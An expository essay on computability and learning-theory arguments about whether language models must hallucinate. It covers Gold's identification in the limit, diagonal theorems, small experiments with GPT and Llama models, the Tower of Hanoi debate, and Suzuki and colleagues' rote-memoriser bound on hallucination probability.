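Theorem 4 adapts results from E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Gold's definition of learning was a popular formal model until the 1980s, according to lecture notes of the same title by Shafer (2021). It requires the learner to settle on one correct program, which Definition 4 does not.

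Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli present Theorem D1 as a result about hallucination, but it guarantees only that errors keep recurring, whereas Definition 4 requires an error in every state. A model that alternates between "natural numbers" and "integers" is right at every other stage, so, judged on that question alone, it is not a hallucinating model under Definition 4. It still fails Gold's test, because it never settles on an answer.

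Gold's definition lets a learner propose programs that run forever on some inputs, while Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli require every model state to halt on every input. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a class of functions for which this difference matters. The inputs are numbers, and each function's output for 0 is the number of a program that computes the whole function. Gold's learner needs only that one example, because it can read off the number and propose the program. A model can't safely do the same, since other training data might give it the number of a program that never halts. No model can learn every function in this class under the 2024 definition.

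Theorem 3 depends on the requirement to halt. Without it, a model could ignore its training data and run program number i after i examples. For every computable function, the model would then reach a state with no errors, although it would have learned nothing. This model fails Gold's definition because it never settles on one program. Zeugmann and Zilles also give the corresponding impossibility result for Gold's definition, that no computable learner can identify every computable function in the limit.

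Under Gold's definition, two classes can each be learnable even when their union is not. One learner can learn the functions that describe themselves in this way, and another can learn the functions that are 0 almost everywhere, but Zeugmann and Zilles show that no single learner can learn both classes. The positive results for the 2024 definition imply that this can't happen under that definition.

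### What a model can learn

The functions that a given model can learn without hallucinating all belong to one computably enumerable set of total computable functions (Theorem E2). To prove this, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli list the states that the model reaches when trained on every possible finite training set. A state that makes no errors on a function computes that function, so the list includes a state that computes each function the model can learn without hallucinating.

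Theorem E3 is the converse. For every computably enumerable set of total computable functions, some model can learn all its members. Together, the theorems imply that learnable classes can be combined under the 2024 definition, because a program can merge two lists into one by taking functions from each in turn.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli credit both theorems to Gold and to Bārzdiņš and Freivalds's *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (1972). Zeugmann and Zilles prove that the same boundary holds for learners whose hypotheses must all be total functions.

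The model in Theorem E3 can use a method of Gold's called learning by enumeration. As the textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* explains, the learner has a fixed list of hypotheses and always proposes the first one that fits the data so far. Suppose its list of possible queues starts with these three rules:

- People stand in alphabetical order.
- People stand in reverse alphabetical order.
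- People with shorter names stand first, and those with names of equal length stand in alphabetical order.

Suppose also that the third rule is correct. The learner starts with the first rule and keeps it after learning that Ana is ahead of Ben. It then wrongly answers "no" when asked whether Dev is ahead of Cleo. Once it learns the correct answer, it drops the first rule, skips the second because that rule would put Ben ahead of Ana, and adopts the third. No later example can contradict the third rule, so the learner keeps it.

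The method works for any function on the list, since the training data eventually rule out every wrong function ahead of the correct one. The learner can't determine when it has reached the correct function, because a later example could still contradict its current choice.

A model also needs a definite state when no function on the list fits the data, and an endless search would not provide one. In *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks solve this by limiting how far down the list the learner looks. The limit rises by one with each example, and if no function within it fits, the learner proposes the last one it checked. If the list is numbered from zero, the learner changes its proposal at most n times before it settles on function number n.

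### All polynomial-time functions

Since a program can list all functions computable in polynomial time, Theorem E3 implies that a single model can learn every such function without hallucinating. The list includes alphabetical order, binary addition and sorting. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli accept that adding layers to a language model might "possibly eliminate" hallucination for these functions.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which provides a function that no polynomial-time model can match. That function can't be computable in polynomial time, because a program for it would be a polynomial-time model that matches it. The model that learns all polynomial-time functions also has no single polynomial bound on its running time. Each of its states runs in polynomial time, but some functions need a higher power of the input's length than others.

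Bārzdiņš and Freivalds also described the learnable classes in terms of running time. In the version that Zeugmann and Zilles prove, a class is learnable exactly when a single computable time limit is enough for every function in it, apart from finitely many inputs for each function. For polynomial-time functions, a limit of 2 to the power of the input's length is enough, because it eventually exceeds every polynomial. No such limit exists for the set of all computable orders, because some model could then learn all of them, contrary to Theorem 4.

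Theorem E3 is weaker than it sounds, since a model can satisfy it without learning from its data. Given a list of functions, suppose a model computes the i-th function after i examples, whatever the examples are. Then for every function on the list, the model has a state that makes no errors, so it does not hallucinate with respect to any of them. Learning by enumeration is better because it uses the examples and keeps the correct function once it finds it, but Definition 4 does not take this into account.

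Learning by enumeration is also impractically slow. If the correct program is 1,000 bits long, about 2^1000 shorter programs may come before it on the list. Bārzdiņš and Freivalds showed that a learner can make far fewer errors by taking a majority vote over the functions. Suppose there are 1,024 possible functions, each of which outputs "yes" or "no". The learner predicts whichever answer most of the remaining functions give, so each error rules out at least half of them. It makes at most ten errors, whereas learning by enumeration could make 1,023.

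Freivalds and colleagues describe a version for infinite lists that gives later functions less weight in the vote. It makes about log₂ n errors, plus smaller terms, on the nth function. For the 1,000-bit program, that is little more than 1,000 errors.

Podnieks (1977) proved in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies* that strategies with so few errors need about 2^(2^(cm)) computation steps to make the m-th prediction, where c is a constant. If c were 1, the sixth prediction would take 2^64 steps, or about 1.8 × 10^19. So one model can in principle learn every polynomial-time function, but these methods don't provide a practical way to build it.

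### Online learning and PAC learning

The log₂ n bound grows with the function's position on the list, so it does not provide the fixed limit on mistakes that online learning requires. No fixed limit exists for the functions that are 0 almost everywhere, which the memoriser learns under Definition 4, because an adversary can force any learner to make arbitrarily many mistakes.

The learner predicts the output for each new string, and the adversary chooses 0 or 1, whichever differs from the prediction. After a thousand strings the adversary stops, and the function returns 0 from then on. The learner has made a thousand mistakes, and the function still belongs to the class. The largest number of mistakes an adversary can force is called the class's Littlestone dimension, which is infinite here. Theorem 4 uses much the same method, but its adversary never stops.

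Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning in 1984. The training examples and test inputs come from the same probability distribution, and the learner must achieve an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit on the number of training examples depends on ε and δ, and must be enough for every function in the class and every distribution. Unlike PAC learning, Definition 4 allows no errors in the successful state, but it allows any finite amount of training.

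The functions that are 0 almost everywhere are not PAC learnable. Suppose examples are drawn uniformly from 1,000 strings, a coin toss decides whether the output for each of these strings is 0 or 1, and the output for every other string is 0. After 500 examples, a learner has seen at most half of the strings and can only guess the rest, so its average error rate is at least 25%. For any larger number of examples, a larger set of strings causes the same problem.

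Other classes are PAC learnable but not learnable under the 2024 definition. Suppose f labels a fraction between 0 and 1 "yes" if it lies below some cutoff, which can be any number whose digits a program can compute. A learner that uses the largest fraction labelled "yes" so far as its own cutoff makes errors only in the gap between that fraction and the true cutoff. Ninety examples are enough for an error rate of at most 5% with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. But some gap always remains, and an adversary can keep narrowing down the cutoff's position within it so that, as in Theorem 4, every state is wrong about at least one input.

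Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli note that the set of all computable functions is not PAC learnable, but they don't base their argument on this. That result shows only that learning fails within fixed limits, and they ask whether hallucination would remain even with unlimited time and data.

### Two experiments from 2023 and 2024

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli tested five models on two small tasks related to these theorems. The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3, each with 70 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. All five worked from examples in the prompt, with no further training.

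The items in the ordering task were binary numbers written in substitute symbols, which were meant to stop the models from repeating what they had read about numbers. The letter b stood for 0, a for 1, and a dollar sign for "less than", so "b$a" meant that zero is less than one. The prompt contained the rules of the relation, including that if x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z. It then gave examples covering the numbers from zero to eight or from zero to sixteen, followed by a new statement for the model to label "true", "false" or "unknown".

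Some questions compared two numbers that both appeared in the examples but were not compared there. Others included at least one number missing from the examples. For each kind, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli chose five random pairs and tested each pair in both directions, making ten statements. A model passed if it got all ten right in at least one of three runs. When a number was missing from the examples, the model could also pass by answering "unknown" to all ten.

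All five models failed all four conditions. When both numbers were in the examples, the models could not combine comparisons to reach the answer. When a number was missing, they tended to give contradictory answers, such as "unknown" to a statement and "true" to its reverse. A program that always replied "unknown" would have passed both conditions with missing numbers.

The results don't include error rates, since a model that got nine out of ten answers right counted as failing, just like one that got none right. The prompt may also have made the task harder by telling the models to answer directly. The examples that Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli print link each number to the next, so comparing zero with eight could take eight links, and the instruction probably discouraged the models from writing them out.

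The experiment doesn't test Theorem 4. It used ordinary numerical order, which a short program can compute, rather than an order built to contradict each model. When both numbers were in the examples, the rules determined the answer, whereas in Theorem 4 the data don't determine it. The experiment reasonably accepted "unknown" when a number was missing from the examples, but under the theorem that reply is always an error. The failures are evidence of poor reasoning in these five models.

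The other task was to return the first, second or fifth character of a string. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli chose it as an example of a task that some models can learn, by Theorem E3. The prompt contained five examples with random strings of 16 characters. The test used five new strings of 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 characters, and a model passed if it got all five right in at least one of three runs.

All the models did well on the first character. For the second, Llama 2 failed at every length and the other four passed at every length. For the fifth, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo passed with 16 and 64 characters but failed with 256 and 1,024, while the other three models failed even with 16.

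Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli suggest that the training data contained too few examples of counting and indexing, or that the models had not reached the theoretical limits of their abilities. Another likely cause is that language models receive text as tokens, so the fifth character may be in the middle of a token.

The examples also don't determine the rule for longer strings. In a string of 16 characters, the fifth character from the start is also the twelfth from the end, so "the fifth character" and "the twelfth character from the end" both fit all five examples. The two rules give different answers for a string of 64 characters. "The fifth character" is the more natural rule, and learning by enumeration would find it first if it came earlier on the list.

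## Listing every string of a given length: limits of time and of computability

In another experiment, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli asked the same five models to list every string of a given length. With the letters a and b and a length of 2, the list is aa, ab, ba, bb, and the number of strings doubles with each added letter. They consider the task "intellectually simple" for people, but predict that every current model will hallucinate on it once the strings are long enough. Unlike the functions in the diagonal theorems, the function for this task doesn't depend on the model, so anyone can write the question before choosing a model.

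### The experiment

The models were asked to list all the strings directly, without a script or an approximation. A run succeeded if the output contained every string of the right length and no others, with repeats allowed. As in the other experiments, a model passed if at least one of its three runs succeeded. The tests went up to length 7 for a two-letter alphabet and length 5 for a three-letter alphabet.

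| Model | Longest success with a and b | Longest success with a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Length 2 (4 strings) | Length 1 (3 strings) |
| Llama 3 | Length 3 (8 strings) | Length 3 (27 strings) |
| GPT-3.5 | Length 5 (32 strings) | Length 3 (27 strings) |
| GPT-4 | Length 6 (64 strings) | Length 4 (81 strings) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length 6 (64 strings) | Length 5 (243 strings) |

Every model failed at length 7 with two letters, where the answer has 128 strings, or 896 characters without separators. That fits in even the smallest context window, 4,096 tokens. GPT-4 managed 64 strings and Llama 2 only 4, which seems to contradict Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's conclusion that a model's size and context window make little difference and that the models are "equally poor".

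GPT-4 Turbo listed 243 strings of five letters but failed to list 128 strings of seven letters, so the number of strings can't be the whole explanation. It also failed the five-letter task when the letters were x, y and z instead of a, b and c. Renaming the letters doesn't change how many steps the task takes, so a shortage of time can't explain that failure.

As in the ordering task, the pass mark doesn't distinguish near misses from complete failures. A model that gets each string right 99% of the time, independently, completes a list of 128 strings in only 28% of runs and has a 62% chance of at least one success in three runs.

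### Problems that take too long

The prediction comes from a table of "hallucination-prone" problems in the same paper. If a problem takes more steps than a model can perform, the model cannot solve it, whatever its training. These are the main entries, apart from the ordering task and the set of all computable problems:

| Problem | Question | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Which strings of length n can one make from two letters? | The answer has 2^n strings |
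| Subset sum | Do some of these n integers add up to q? | NP-complete |
| Satisfiability | Can some choice of true or false for each of n variables make this formula true? | NP-complete |
| Propositional entailment | Is the second formula true whenever the first is? | co-NP-complete |
| Presburger arithmetic | Can one prove this statement about adding and comparing natural numbers? | Takes at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps, for some constant c > 0 |
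| First-order entailment | Does this conclusion follow from this premise, in a logic with "every" and "some"? | No program can answer every such question |

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. One problem in NP is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. For the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the target 17, the answer is yes, and the evidence is that 3 + 14 = 17. Checking this takes one addition, but finding it by trial may mean going through all the subsets, of which there are 16 for four numbers and about 10^15 for fifty.

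A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for everything in NP. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of an NP-complete problem gives a co-NP-complete problem, whose "no" answers are easy to check given the right evidence. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it, so the entries for subset sum, satisfiability and propositional entailment depend on that assumption.

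The entries for listing and Presburger arithmetic don't depend on it. Writing 2^n strings takes at least 2^n steps. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved the bound for Presburger arithmetic in 1974, and it is high enough that even models allowed 2^n steps fail.

### What the bounds imply at length 7

These bounds describe what happens as inputs grow without end. Suppose a model may take n^10 steps to list the strings of length n. There are 2^n such strings, and this number doesn't overtake n^10 until length 59. At length 7, the model may take about 282 million steps to write 128 strings. A model could also store the correct lists for the first seven lengths, as the memoriser would, and the bound would still hold for longer strings.

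A limit on space can cause failure at shorter lengths than a limit on time. GPT-4's context window of 8,192 tokens cannot hold both the prompt and the 8,192 strings of length 13, even at one token each. This version of GPT-4 should therefore fail by length 13. Its failure at length 7 needs another explanation, such as an error in tracking its position in the list, so it does not support the running-time argument.

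The entries for satisfiability and subset sum concern worst cases as well as growing inputs. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time model gets some formulas wrong, but it could still be right about all the formulas people ask about. Subset sum is easy when the numbers are small. Given a hundred positive integers below 1,000, a program can record which totals their subsets reach, because there are fewer than 100,000 possible totals.

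The bounds also don't force a model to say anything false. Asked for all strings of length 100, a model could reply that there are 2^100 of them and that it can't write them out. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's ground truth function returns the full list, so this true reply counts as a mismatch. A list that omits one string but is presented as complete is also a mismatch, but only the false list would mislead a user.

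### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A similar question arose in 2025 over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so a written solution roughly doubles in length with each extra disk, as the list of strings does with each extra letter.

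Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The models also wrote fewer intermediate steps as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

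Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. Some models' answers ended early with a note that they had been cut short, and one note read "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen estimated that a model with 64,000 tokens could write out a solution for 12 or 13 disks, but acknowledged that the collapse came well before that.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the wrong moves appeared early, long before the models reached their output limits. That is good evidence of real errors, though it doesn't apply to replies in which a model stopped deliberately. Their grading counted both wrong moves and deliberate stops as failures, as Definition 4 would, but only an illegal move presented as a solution resembles a hallucination in the ordinary sense.

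Another puzzle in the study had a mistaken ground truth. Pairs of actors and agents had to cross a river by boat, and Lawsen pointed out that this is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. A model that correctly said so would have failed the test. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues then limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

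They also observed that finding those 11 moves takes a far smaller search than finding the 255 moves in the Tower of Hanoi. They suspect that the models saw few river puzzles of this size in training because such puzzles are rare on the web. They write that comparisons of computational complexity are asymptotic and don't hold for puzzles this small. The same caution applies to strings of length 7.

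### Long answers with code and with many calls

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Listing every string of a given length is at least as easy to program. For length 7, a program can count from 0 to 127 in seven-digit binary and print "a" for each 0 and "b" for each 1.

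Shojaee and colleagues object that letting models use such tools would not show whether they can carry out the steps themselves. This is a fair reason to forbid code in a test of reasoning, but a user who just wants the list would prefer the program. Under the 2024 definition, answering with the program's text does not match f, because f returns the list, but a chatbot that runs the program and returns its output can match f.

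A model can also produce a very long answer one step at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, report that their system completed a Tower of Hanoi task of over a million moves, about as many as 20 disks require, without a mistake. The system makes separate calls to a language model for each move, giving it only the information needed for that move. It discards replies with warning signs such as a faulty format, and repeats the call until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes, k.

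If each call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

`1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)`

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the system would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. With k = 4, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in 100 million, and the system has about a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without error. According to Meyerson and colleagues, relatively small models without extended reasoning are good enough for this.

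The number of calls doubles with each added disk, so the system as a whole does not run in polynomial time. The bound in the 2024 table therefore does not apply to it, because that bound covers models with a polynomial time limit. But the task still takes many steps. In the legend behind the puzzle, monks have to move 64 disks, which Meyerson and colleagues estimate would take 585 billion years. Listing every string of 64 letters from a two-letter alphabet would take about as long at one string a second.

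### A fixed budget of operations

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base a stricter argument on the number of operations a model performs. They estimate this number as N²·d for a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the vector that represents each token. It doesn't depend on what the prompt asks. On their computer, a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations for a 17-token prompt. Their theorem is that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is less than N.

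The paper's first example is the task of listing every string of length n. By the paper's own description, the model does a new calculation for every token it produces, so a longer reply comes with more computation. Each string in the list follows from the previous one by a simple rule. The maximum length of the reply is what stops the model in principle, since a list of 2^n strings will exceed it once n is large enough.

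Another example is multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers), which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. A prompt containing both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, one for each number, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³ for every n. The model may well get the product wrong, but by the paper's estimate it can perform more than enough operations to get it right. The theorem's condition is therefore too weak, because a task can take n³ steps and still fit within N² steps.

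The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which shows that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less. So for any fixed time limit, some tasks need more time, but showing that a particular task does requires a separate proof.

Sikka and Sikka also argue that models often can't check one another's work. Without shortcuts, a model would have to compare a route through 20 cities with about 10^17 others to confirm that it is the shortest. A standard shortcut, which stores the best partial routes, needs only about 400 million steps. Other answers are easy to check, such as a proposed solution to a subset sum problem.

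They doubt that reasoning models overcome the limit, partly because these models generate too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This reasoning holds for a model with a fixed token limit and a task that keeps growing. They concede that several models working together can do more, and the million-move result is an example.

Their use of "hallucination" also differs from the 2024 definition because it includes replies that happen to be correct even though the model did not carry out the task properly. Under Definition 4, a correct string is a match however the model arrived at it.

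### Questions that no program can answer in general

First-order entailment differs from the other problems in the table because no amount of time is enough to decide every case. In an easy case, "Every shark is a fish" and "Bruce is a shark" together entail "Bruce is a fish". If a conclusion follows, a program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find one. If it doesn't follow, the search may never end, and no program can recognise every such case.

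Another diagonal construction shows that the halting problem is also uncomputable. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program halts. One could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist.

Mohsin and colleagues show that every computable model that answers these questions with yes or no is wrong about infinitely many of them. If a model were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of the correct answers to those would let it solve the halting problem.

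This is a statement about the whole set of questions. For any single program, either "yes" or "no" is correct, and a model that always gives that answer is right about it. A model can also avoid false statements altogether by running the program for a million steps and replying either "It halts" or "It has not halted after a million steps". The second reply is true, but it counts as a mismatch if f allows only yes and no.

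### Gödel, Banerjee and the continuum hypothesis

Banerjee and colleagues (2024) use the halting problem to argue that people will have to live with hallucinations. Suzuki and colleagues say this argument constructs a concrete case of unavoidable hallucination by reduction to the halting problem. A program that could tell whether any given answer is correct could also judge the answer "Yes, this program halts", and so would solve the halting problem. Therefore, no program can detect every false answer if the questions include all those about halting. However, a model doesn't have to assert an answer it can't verify, so this alone doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

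The argument also draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a program leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* describes this part of the argument as the claim that a model can't verify its responses because its training set is incomplete. But Gödel's theorem is about what can be proved from axioms, and a training set can be incomplete simply because it lacks a document such as a train timetable.

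*Loki's Dance of Illusions* similarly infers from Gödel's and Turing's results that some propositions will always remain indeterminable, "inevitably leading to hallucinations". It adds that a model cannot predict how many tokens it will generate, because the halting problem for language models is undecidable. That could be true of an idealised model with no limit on reply length. A real model has a maximum reply length, so it always halts, and if decoding is deterministic, running it gives the number of tokens.

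A model can still give a true answer about an unprovable statement. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis. Mathematicians have proved that the usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute it, so a model can truthfully say that. The example doesn't provide a general method, because if ZFC is consistent, no program can sort all statements of set theory into provable, refutable and neither. A model that always chose one of the three would therefore sometimes be wrong. Suzuki and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and their Theorem 8 shows that errors can be unavoidable even when every question has an acceptable answer.

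### When the ground truth need not be computable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli define hallucination for a computable ground truth function, but the function f for first-order entailment isn't computable. The formula in Definition 4 still makes sense for f because it only compares outputs. The proof that hallucination is inevitable also becomes very short. Every model state is computable, so if a state matched f on every input, f would be computable too. Therefore no state can match f on every input, no matter which examples the model was trained on or how many.

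This removes the main weakness of Theorem 3, in which the function depends on the model. Halting, like the function in Theorem 8, is one fixed function that no computable model can compute correctly on every input, and people had a use for it long before language models. The result is still about a complete set of answers, while a programmer usually wants to know whether a particular loop halts.

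If f is uncomputable, the definition also loses its appeal, which was that anyone could check a reply mechanically by running a program for f. No such program exists for halting, and no program could generate the full stream of training pairs, although every pair in it exists. In practice, an evaluator can only test a model on programs that have already halted or that someone has proved will run forever. Any such test is a finite list of questions, so a model that memorises the answers can pass it.

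## A memorised table of answers: infinitely many errors with little probability

A program that only memorises answers can also do well outside a test if most people ask the same few questions. Suzuki and colleagues base their main result on such a program, the rote memoriser. It works like the memoriser in the addition example but returns the empty string instead of 0 for any input it has not stored.

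For addition, the empty string is never correct, so the rote memoriser is wrong about infinitely many sums, however many it has stored. How often a user meets one of these errors depends on which sums people ask for. Suppose the inputs are numbered from zero and input i comes up with probability `(1/2)^(i+1)`. Half of all questions are then input 0, a quarter are input 1, an eighth are input 2, and so on. Once the program has stored the answers to the first m inputs, it is wrong only about the rest, whose total probability is

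`(1/2)^(m+1) + (1/2)^(m+2) + ... = (1/2)^m`

With ten stored answers, the program is wrong about 0.1% of the time (1 in 1,024), and with twenty, about one time in a million. In both cases it is wrong on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues use nearly the same example, but they give the probability of input i as `(1/2)^i`, and those probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

Random training data would fill the table more slowly. The tenth input comes up only once in 1,024 draws on average, so the first ten examples would mostly repeat the most common inputs. After m random draws, the expected error probability in this example is about 1.44/m. Reducing it to 0.1% takes about 1,400 examples, and to one in a million about 1.4 million.

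### Hallucination probability

Suzuki and colleagues define the *hallucination probability* of a model h as

`HP_μ(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S))`

Here μ is a probability distribution over input strings, S is an input drawn from it, and F₀(S) is the set of acceptable outputs for S. Statisticians call the hallucination probability the 0-1 risk. If the training data are correct, the rote memoriser's hallucination probability is at most the total probability of the inputs it has not seen. That total roughly equals the hallucination rate of calibrated models under the assumptions in *Innovation* (2026).

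An empty reply counts as an error under this definition unless the acceptable-output set includes it, although no user would mistake it for a fact. So the rote memoriser never hallucinates in the ordinary sense. To have a low hallucination probability as defined here, a model must answer nearly every question it receives as well as avoid plausible falsehoods.

The number of errors a model makes does not determine its hallucination probability. The flawed adder gets only thirteen plus eleven wrong, but if half of its users ask for that sum, its hallucination probability is 50%. The rote memoriser makes infinitely many errors, yet its hallucination probability is near zero.

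Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use Theorem 2, which shows that there are infinitely many errors, to answer the objection that hallucination "could be negligible". Mohsin and colleagues also present infinitely many errors as the more practical finding. But infinitely many errors can have a negligible total probability, so Theorem 2 does not answer the objection.

A recent result about a different task also separates the number of errors from their rate. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study a program that receives one new string from an unknown language at each step and must produce another string of that language that it has not yet seen. In the original version of the problem, by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, a successful program may make only finitely many errors. Panigrahi and colleagues allow infinitely many, as long as the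 long-run error rate stays within a limit. For instance, a program that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes infinitely many errors but only 20 in its first million steps, and its error rate tends to zero. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that, for some collections of languages, a program can achieve a long-run error rate of zero but cannot make only finitely many errors.

They also point out that a program can have a low error rate even when a large share of the distinct strings it produces are wrong, because it may repeat a few correct ones many times. Someone who wants a varied list of true statements would care about that share, whereas someone who reads one reply at a time would care about the error rate.

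Another advantage of hallucination probability is that testing can estimate it. A state with a hallucination probability of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of answering 3,000 independently drawn questions without an error.

### Theorem 21

With their Theorem 21, Suzuki and colleagues extend the example to every ground truth and every distribution of inputs. A developer chooses two tolerances, ε_H for the hallucination probability and ε_T for the risk of unlucky training data. There is then some number of examples beyond which the rote memoriser's hallucination probability is below ε_H with probability at least 1 − ε_T. The theorem has these assumptions:

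- The training inputs are independent draws from the distribution that also produces the inputs in use.
- Every training output is acceptable for its input.
- There is enough training data.

Suzuki and colleagues admit that error-free training outputs are a strong assumption. They say essentially the same result holds if only the most frequent output for each input has to be acceptable, but they leave out the details.

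A developer cannot use this form of the theorem to work out how many examples are enough, because the number depends on an unknown distribution. The uniform version gives one number that works for every distribution in a family. For each length, the developer must know a minimum share of inputs that are no longer than that. Very long inputs may still occur, but these minimums limit how often.

The uniform version of Theorem 21 restricts the distributions and allows any ground truth, including an uncomputable one, whereas PAC learning restricts the functions to be learned and allows any distribution. The theorem so covers even the function in Theorem 8, on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. Given enough correct examples of that function, the rote memoriser would still be wrong about infinitely many inputs, but users would almost never encounter them. No program could generate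 those examples, so the theorem has to assume that they exist.

### How much data the table needs

Suppose that the alphabet has q symbols and that at most a fraction t of inputs are longer than n. There are fewer than q^(n+1) strings of length n or less. The proof writes off the long inputs, and also the rarest of the short ones, up to a total probability of t. Each remaining string has a probability of at least t/q^(n+1), so it will probably turn up in training if the number of examples is several times q^(n+1)/t. The number that Suzuki and colleagues require is

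`m = (q^(n+1) / t) × ln(q^(n+1) / (2t))`

The hallucination probability is then below 2t with probability at least 1 − 2t.

Their statement of this result mistakenly prints |Σ\*|, the number of all strings, where q should be. That number is infinite, so the formula would require infinitely many examples. Their proof uses |Σ|, the number of symbols in the alphabet, which must be what they meant.

With a two-letter alphabet, n = 3 and t = 0.04, there are 15 strings, counting the empty one, and q^(n+1) is 16. The formula gives 400 × ln 200, or 2,120, examples to keep the hallucination probability below 8% with probability at least 92%. Most of these examples are repeats. If all 15 strings were equally likely, about 50 draws would be enough on average to see every one. The formula gives a larger number because it also has to cover distributions in which some strings are rare.

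The same calculation for longer inputs, again with t = 0.04, gives these figures:

| Symbols | Length n | Strings up to length n | Examples required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 2,120 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,047 | About 520,000 |
| 2 | 20 | About 2.1 million | About 900 million |
| 50,000 | 10 | About 10^47 | About 1.5 × 10^55 |

The numbers grow exponentially because each extra symbol multiplies the number of strings by q, and the theorem places no restrictions on the ground truth. If any output could be correct for any input, the program can't infer one answer from another, so it has to be given almost all of them.

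A better program can't avoid this growth without further assumptions. As in the PAC example with 1,000 equally likely strings, a program that has seen at most half of the possible inputs can only guess the rest. Suzuki and colleagues prove that in this case, for any training procedure, there is a ground truth for which the average hallucination probability is at least 50%. This is twice the earlier figure because the correct output can be any string, not only 0 or 1. Without a bound on input lengths, no fixed number of examples avoids this result, because the inputs may come from a set more than twice as large as that number.

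They stress that real models do not need this much data, because language has regularities. A model that has learned to add, for example, needs no table of sums. But they also say it is hard to find a mathematically convenient assumption that real language satisfies, and Theorem 21 makes no such assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any existing model has a low hallucination probability, or could reach one with the data developers can collect.

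### Data, algorithms and Shannon's theorem

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucination causes problems in practice, people should blame the data or the algorithm, not an innate limit derived from a diagonal argument. They are right about the diagonal argument, because Theorem 21 covers every ground truth, including those built to contradict a model. Such a construction therefore cannot by itself make a model with enough data err often.

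Blaming the data or the algorithm is less informative because these two categories cover almost every fault. Data faults include poor quality and insufficient quantity, and algorithmic faults include the computing time a task needs. Suzuki and colleagues also require only that a suitable combination of data and algorithm exist, "regardless of whether it is realistically preparable". By this standard, a developer who lacks 10^55 examples has a dataset problem, even though nobody could ever fix it.

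Storage is another limit, since the rote memoriser has as much memory as it needs. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) calculate how much memory a model needs to tell a set of known facts from a far larger set of plausible false claims. A model that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of the false claims needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, which is about 7 bits for an error rate of 1%, 10 for 0.1% and 20 for one in a million. Even with perfect training data, a model therefore accepts some false claims unless it has enough memory or rejects some true facts.

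Suzuki and colleagues use information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data, to argue that errors of tiny probability do not matter. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem gives the limit on how far a long random message can be compressed. If each symbol carries H bits of information on average, slightly more than mH bits are enough for m symbols, with a risk of loss that tends to zero as m grows.

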